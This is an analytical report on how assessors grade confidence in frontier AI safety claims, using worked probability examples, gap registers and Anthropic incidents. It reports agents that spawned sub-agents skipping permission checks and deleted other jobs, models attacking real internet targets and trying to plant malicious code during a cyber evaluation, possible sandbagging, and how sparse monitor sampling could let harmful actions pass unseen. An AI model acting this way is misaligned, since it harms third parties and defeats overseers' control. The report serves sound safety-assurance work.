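Suppose for simplicity that the model enables either no novices or at least one in ten to complete the attack. In the better study, a dangerous model would then have a chance of at most 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent, of producing no successes by luck. The assessors add 5 percent for the possibility that the model recognised the exercise and held back, and another 5 percent for the possibility that the target network was harder to attack than real ones, which brings the total to 11.5 percent. A harmless model would certainly produce no successes, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.115, or about 8.7, and confidence rises from 0.70 to just over 0.95.

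The result depended on the check for sandbagging. Without it, the assessors might have put the chance that the model held back at 15 percent, and confidence would have reached only 0.92.

For the regraded logs, the assessors judge that a dangerous model would have had an even chance of producing the same result, since few novices could finish in a day whatever help they had. The ratio is 2, which raises confidence from 0.70 to 0.82. That figure is too high if the assessors had already counted the logs when they settled on 0.70, because then only the regrading is new. They refuse the upgrade and keep the original reason for the medium grade on the record. The developer could still truthfully announce that independent experts had found no successes among 40 novices, and someone who read only the announcement could not tell this study from the better one.

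Even the better study supports only a lenient claim. If thousands of novices might try, a success rate of one in a hundred could be too high, and the nonprofit would need about 420 participants instead of 40 to test that threshold equally well. The upgrade also applies to only one strand, and three strands graded high do not guarantee a high grade for the top claim.

### Unsettled science and opaque evidence

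The conditions depend on outsiders being able to test a developer's claims. Cotra doubts they can yet do this for loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human direction. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine its operators. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. AI that automates its own development could also change the risk within months, which makes forecasts unreliable. Cotra therefore considers the current talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature.

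This is an argument against making outside verification the main task now, but it strengthens the case for outside evidence. Cotra wants third parties to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk and finding creative ways to test them. Cotra also wants companies to publish far more evidence of their own. Such an investigation may well produce the first claim precise enough to grade.

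Under the seven conditions, a claim too vague to test stays at medium confidence or lower. If the science is as immature as Cotra believes, high confidence about loss of control would be unjustified. Blocking almost every upgrade in that area would then be correct, though some developers might object to it.

Requiring outside evidence could also lead developers to concentrate on narrow claims, because outsiders can test them. A company might earn high grades for ten small claims while making no claim about the most worrying scenario. Cotra observes that no company's public safety claims adequately cover the important questions about loss of control. Upgrading existing claims does not fill these gaps, so assessors have to judge separately whether the strands cover the whole risk.

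Cotra also asks for "evidence transparency", which means publishing as much of the evidence behind a conclusion as possible so that readers can reach their own. Other scientists can then judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. An assessor who has seen the raw data can justifiably raise a grade even if the data stay secret, but a member of the public who sees only the verdict has weaker evidence and may reasonably stay at medium. Publication should therefore be an eighth condition when a developer wants outsiders to rely on the grade.

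Full transparency is rarely possible. Cotra acknowledges that METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face described its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code.

### Cost, delay and confidentiality

Serious outside work is slow. For METR's assessment of Anthropic's rate of progress, collecting and analyzing the evidence took eleven weeks. If a grade expires six months after evidence collection starts, work of that length leaves the developer only about fifteen weeks to use the grade, and by then it may have a newer model.

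The delay is less serious because a developer can still act on medium confidence; the conditions restrict only what it may call high confidence. A company in a hurry could release the model to a few vetted customers, or keep extra safeguards in place, while the study continues. It could also agree on the claim and the method during training, so that evaluators can start as soon as the model is ready. The EU code's exemption for models at least as safe as an earlier one saves further work, although an upgrade would require evidence that the new model is at least as safe. Developers also have some choice over how fast they move. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

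A shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to overcome. If every developer required an outside study for every strand, the few capable groups would spend much of their time on minor claims. IEC 61508 requires assessors to be more independent when the consequences of failure are more serious. Applying the same rule here would reserve outside groups for the strands where a mistake would be worst.

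Confidentiality is a separate problem because a thorough evaluator will learn trade secrets and perhaps details that could help an attacker. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators could not disclose confidential information but would otherwise be largely free to publish, including their concerns about how the developer behaved during the review. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, recommends tiered disclosure. For example, the public might see the claim, the method and the verdict, while a regulator sees the data. Each audience could then base its confidence grade on what it has seen.

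Vague rules on confidentiality can also discourage a company's own staff from helping evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. The company accused them of breaking its policies on sensitive information, which they dispute, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026). Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff "rely on close collaboration with outside experts" and need well-defined procedures for it. A written agreement before each study could settle what the evaluator may see, keep and publish, and which employees may speak to the evaluator.

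### Where inside evidence is stronger

An outside study is sometimes weaker evidence than a machine-checked proof. Suppose a developer claims that the code of a sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs, never opens a connection to the internet. An outside tester could try thousands of ways out and still miss one. A machine-checked proof covers every case within its assumptions, and anyone with the files can rerun the checker, so it hardly matters who wrote the proof or paid for it.

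The doubt is then whether the proved statement describes the real sandbox. The proof may leave out the hardware, or a maintenance account with wider permissions. In Graydon and Holloway's example, a proof was worthless because someone had entered the wrong premises. An outsider would do better to compare the statement with the installed system than to attack the code at random.

Internal data can also be better than anything an outsider could collect. To show that a filter misses fewer than one dangerous request in 1,000, an outside evaluator would have to invent about 3,000 requests and hope that they resemble real ones. The developer has real requests, and its staff could grade a large random sample of them. This would largely settle whether the result holds for real requests, but readers would have to trust that the sample was random and the grading honest. An outsider can remove most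 of that doubt by drawing the sample and regrading a few hundred items, and leave the rest of the work to the developer.

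## How gaps are recorded, and when a grade is lowered

An assessor who refuses an upgrade has to record why the strand stays at medium, somewhere the next reviewer will find it. Safety engineers have several ways to do this. Some methods show only that support is missing, while others record the reason for a doubt, the decision to accept it, or the limits of what the decision-maker understands.

### Devices for recording what is missing

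The simplest way to record a gap is with a small hollow diamond in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Authors draw it under a claim, or "goal", that they have not yet supported, and call the goal undeveloped. The diamond shows where the argument stops, but not whether the missing support needs only some paperwork or a test that nobody knows how to do. It also doesn't mark claims that rest on poor evidence. Version 3 of the GSN standard, from 2021, added challenges, which let a reviewer attach a counter-argument to part of the case. A challenge records why someone doubts a claim, even if the claim looks finished.

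*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon, 2011) defines an "assurance deficit" as any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence. It divides the case into a safety argument, which covers the hazards and how the developer controls them, and a separate confidence argument, which explains why readers should trust the safety argument. Safety case writers link the two at marked points, each on an inference, an item of context or a piece of evidence. At each point they list the deficits and argue that the remaining ones are acceptable.

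In the novice example, the safety argument would be that the model failed its attack tasks and therefore cannot help a novice. One confidence argument would cover whether the grader marked the tasks correctly, and another whether failure in a one-day test predicts failure over months. This separation makes the main argument easier to follow and shows exactly where each doubt applies. But a busy executive might read only the safety argument and never see the doubts.

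Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) keep doubts inside the main argument in *Assurance 2.0*. If authors cannot yet justify a step, they add a placeholder sideclaim, "something missing here", with no evidence under it. Unlike GSN's diamond, which marks a claim without support, the placeholder can show that well-supported claims are not yet enough to establish their parent claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to use the case to document their search for defeaters, much as engineers log hazards. The case should record a conscious decision to accept each residual doubt, which a diamond or a bare list of deficits does not do.

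All of these devices describe the argument, but the person who approves a release may not understand it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* therefore proposes a small additional case, whose top claim is that this person understands enough to make the decision. The claims below it cover the person's understanding of the safety justification, the system in its setting, the decision itself and how it was framed. For each of these, a "residual-incomprehension register" lists what the person does not understand and whether that matters.

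Suppose engineers have answered every defeater about a monitoring system, but the executive approving the release cannot explain when the monitor is off. Only the incomprehension register would record this gap. The proposal also treats a decision-maker's vague unease as a possible sign of an unidentified defeater. It applies the method to a fictional robotics company that is considering an AI coding agent. It includes tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but these were not tried out, so it is unclear how well they would work on real executives.

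### Which doubt to tackle first

A thorough search can find more defeaters than a team can investigate at once. Barrett and colleagues rank them by four factors: how much the defeater could change confidence in the top claim, whether it could break the argument's logic, how likely it is to hold, and how much effort it would take to resolve. The order affects how quickly a developer reaches an acceptable system, since resolving a defeater may require changing the system as well as the safety case.

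To apply the factors to the novice example, suppose confidence is high in two strands and still medium in the match with deployment, which gives confidence of 0.63 in the top claim. Four defeaters are open. For simplicity, assume that they are independent and that any defeater that holds makes its strand false. The figures are invented.

| Defeater | Chance it holds | Top-claim confidence if refuted | Effort | Gain per week |
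|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader marked some successes as failures | 5% | 0.665 | Half a week | 0.067 |
| The volunteers were less able than real users | 12.5% | 0.72 | 3 weeks | 0.030 |
| One day with simple tools was too little to reveal the model's help | 20% | 0.79 | 12 weeks | 0.013 |
| The threat list omits a route to harm | 5% | 0.665 | 4 weeks | 0.008 |

The team should check the threat list before the twelve-week trial begins, even though this check offers the least gain per week and checking the grader offers the most. The argument fails without the list, and if the list omits a route, the team might have to redesign the trial to cover it.

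The last column also assumes that each defeater turns out to be false. A team that wants to raise its score could therefore favour doubts it expects to dismiss. The defeater about short tests is the most likely to hold, and investigating it could well lower the grade, but it is also the most likely to reveal that the release would be dangerous.

### A worked entry in a gap register

A gap register lists missing evidence and open defeaters, with an owner and a closing condition for each. The entry below covers the doubt about short tests as it might have stood before the outside study. The role names and dates are invented.

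| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Given four weeks and current attack tools, fewer than one in ten novices could complete the attack with the model's help |
| Current grade | Medium (0.70), set on 1 December 2026 |
| Missing evidence | A trial that lasts longer than one day and uses current tools |
| Effect if the doubt is true | The strand fails, and the top claim loses support that it needs |
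| Action until then | Release to vetted customers only |
| Owner | Head of cyber evaluations; the safety director decides when to close the entry |
| Evidence that would close it | No successes among 40 novices in an outside four-week trial with safeguards off, and no sign of sandbagging |
| Evidence that would lower the grade | Several successes in the trial |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the model or its tools change |
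| Redacted evidence | Item R1: three pages of attack tasks, withheld because they could help attackers. The outside testers have read them. Effect on the claim: neutral |

The owner runs the work but cannot declare it finished, which guards against closing an entry merely because a deadline has arrived.

Redactions need their own field because they can hide bad news as well as trade secrets. Anthropic said it redacted text from its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 where publication would either increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. It gave the full text to an internal stress-testing team, planned to show it to some external reviewers, and committed to asking both groups whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, also provides for redacted public reports and aims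 for outside review.

In a short redaction statement in their METR review, Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's publication check.

Readers also need to know whether a redacted passage strengthens or weakens the claim. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that the company listed ten controls protecting its model weights and redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Labeling each redaction "supports", "weakens" or "neutral" would tell readers more without revealing the details, though for security controls even a label might help an attacker.

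### The open hazards in the Nimrod safety case

The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft recorded many gaps, but 14 people still died in an accident in 2006. Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), the official report on the accident, found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", with some hazards in both groups. For many of the open hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work.

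According to the review, BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had completed the task properly. It deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's project team accepted the work with the support of QinetiQ, its independent adviser, which had not checked the reports properly.

One of the open and unclassified hazards was a fire caused by fuel near a hot-air duct. The project team later classed it as "tolerable", on grounds the review found inadequate. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger before the accident, and it recommended shorter, clearer "risk cases". In 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying.

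The Nimrod register failed in two ways that an AI developer could repeat. The people approving the work did not see how much was unfinished. A developer could prevent this by printing the number of open entries next to the top claim. The project team also gave a serious hazard a reassuring label without adequate new evidence. The closing condition in the worked entry would block a change like that by requiring the specified evidence first.

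### What should lower a grade

Review dates work for gaps that someone has foreseen, but some events should lower a grade immediately. The most predictable of these is the introduction of a new model. Evidence about an old model supports claims about a new one only if the two are similar enough. Anthropic (2025) planned for this in its pilot report on sabotage, which relied mainly on evidence from Claude Opus 4. Its closing section listed the conditions under which the argument would also cover a later model, and Opus 4.1 met them. If a new model does not meet such conditions, its grade should depend on evidence about that model, even if it starts lower than its predecessor's.

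An incident can reduce confidence in an existing claim. Suppose assessors are 95 percent confident that a company's monitors would catch a harmful AI agent, and then an agent does damage that the monitors miss. If such a miss is five times as likely when the claim is false, the odds fall from 19 to 3.8 and confidence falls to 79 percent. If it is eight times as likely, confidence falls to about 70 percent, which undoes the upgrade from medium to high. Assessors can lower the grade before a full investigation, because a serious open defeater already rules out a high grade.

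*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident of this type. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computer cluster, outside both logging and automated monitoring. The agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

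Monitors examined only a small sample of other traffic. One of Anthropic's monitors looked at 25 percent of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, but at only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that involved tools. If no other monitor covered that traffic, an agent could take about 1,500 harmful actions before the monitor had a 95 percent chance of examining at least one. A month without alerts from such a monitor is therefore very weak evidence that no harmful actions occurred. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announces that Anthropic has expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, which should narrow this gap.

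Safety engineers have proposed automating part of the search for reasons to lower a grade. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) connects the safety argument to data from the system in use. Engineers identify the most important assumptions, monitor them, analyse how any change affects confidence, and change the system or the case in response. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI by attaching measurable indicators to claims. When an indicator crosses its limit, software alerts staff to the parts of the case that may no longer hold.

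In the novice example, one indicator could be the model's success rate on a fixed set of attack tasks, which staff would remeasure after every update. If the rate rose above an agreed limit, staff would reexamine whether the tests match deployment. The method depends on choosing the right indicators and on the measurements continuing to work.

### Eleven months without biological filters

At Anthropic, one safeguard and its measurements failed together. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where outside contractors chat with models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic left vetting them to outside vendors, and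 acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those vendors as a red-teamer, someone who deliberately tries to make a model misbehave.

A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging of flagged conversations on these platforms. An assessor would therefore have seen no alarms whether or not contractors had misused the models. The absence of alarms had a likelihood ratio of 1, although anyone who did not know about the setting might have taken it as reassurance.

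After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the stored conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have been used for harm as well as good. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

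The review is stronger evidence about the 62 transcripts than about the red-teaming ones. Reviewers found nothing concerning in a random 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, but at 95 percent statistical confidence, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be concerning. Red-teaming was also the job that Anthropic thought an attacker could have got. Reading the other 348 transcripts would have been a modest amount of work for a company of its size, though reviewers might still have struggled to tell a real attacker from a contractor doing the job well.

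Anthropic also concluded that the discovery meant "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This lowers confidence in claims that have nothing to do with contractors. Suppose three necessary strands each have a confidence of 0.95, and the remaining 5 percent of doubt includes a shared 2 percent chance that some setting has silently disabled a safeguard they all depend on. If the discovery raises that shared chance to 10 percent, confidence in each strand falls to about 0.87. Confidence that all three are true falls from 0.89 to 0.82, although nobody has found a fault in any of them. A register should therefore list every strand that relies on the same type of control, not only the one where the fault appeared.

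Anthropic published a risk report in February, while the gap was still open. The report has a subsection on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. But it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as the company wrote in August, and so it overlooked thousands of people whose access had no filters.

### What changed in the August ratings

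Anthropic raised two of its risk ratings from very low to low. One was for the current risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the other as a retrospective change to the rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The company re-rated the risk its models had posed in February because of the contractor gap.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives two further low ratings, for automated research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was less sure about automated research than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement. It also acknowledged substantial uncertainty about novel weapons.

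The rating for misalignment rose mainly because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and removing their normal safeguards. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its report.

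Anthropic nevertheless thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, and The Next Web reports that it raised the rating to "low" to reflect uncertainty. It was sensible to act before the investigation was complete, but this change combined the size of the risk with confidence in the estimate. A reader who sees only "low" cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks harm is more likely or only that its old estimate is less reliable. Anthropic could have expressed the second view directly by, for example, keeping the risk at "very low" and lowering the confidence grade from high to medium.

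thezvi doubts that the arguments ever supported "very low". One of the eight main claims in the August report of Anthropic is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". Total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so if that part is low, the total cannot be very low. Anthropic could answer that it used the word more loosely for a single claim than for the overall rating, but without published definitions a reader cannot check this.

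Anthropic also lists limitations of its misalignment argument. For example, models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and dangerous abilities could appear suddenly with scale. Either limitation could be an entry in a gap register, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has given each one an owner and a closing condition.

The report also contains an assessment of its misalignment section by an instance of Mythos 5 with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model called the section largely faithful but criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment. It suggested publishing an account of the incident without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A model that assesses evidence about its own safety is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, but this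 assessment alerted readers to a gap they would not otherwise have known about.

### When the claim changes instead of the grade

Developers can also avoid lowering a grade by rewriting the claim. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, but says they do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the company would have struggled to justify high confidence that its models were below the threshold.

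There may be good reasons for the new wording. thezvi thinks the substitution of expertise is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that the wording leaves out other ways to help an attacker. thezvi also accepts that companies sometimes need to relax their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to cross a threshold.

A gap register can show when a developer has replaced one claim with another. The developer would keep the old claim on record with its lowered grade and the date, then enter the new claim separately and grade it on its own evidence. If the old claim had fallen from high to medium, the new one could still earn a high grade, but readers would see that the grade applied to a different claim.
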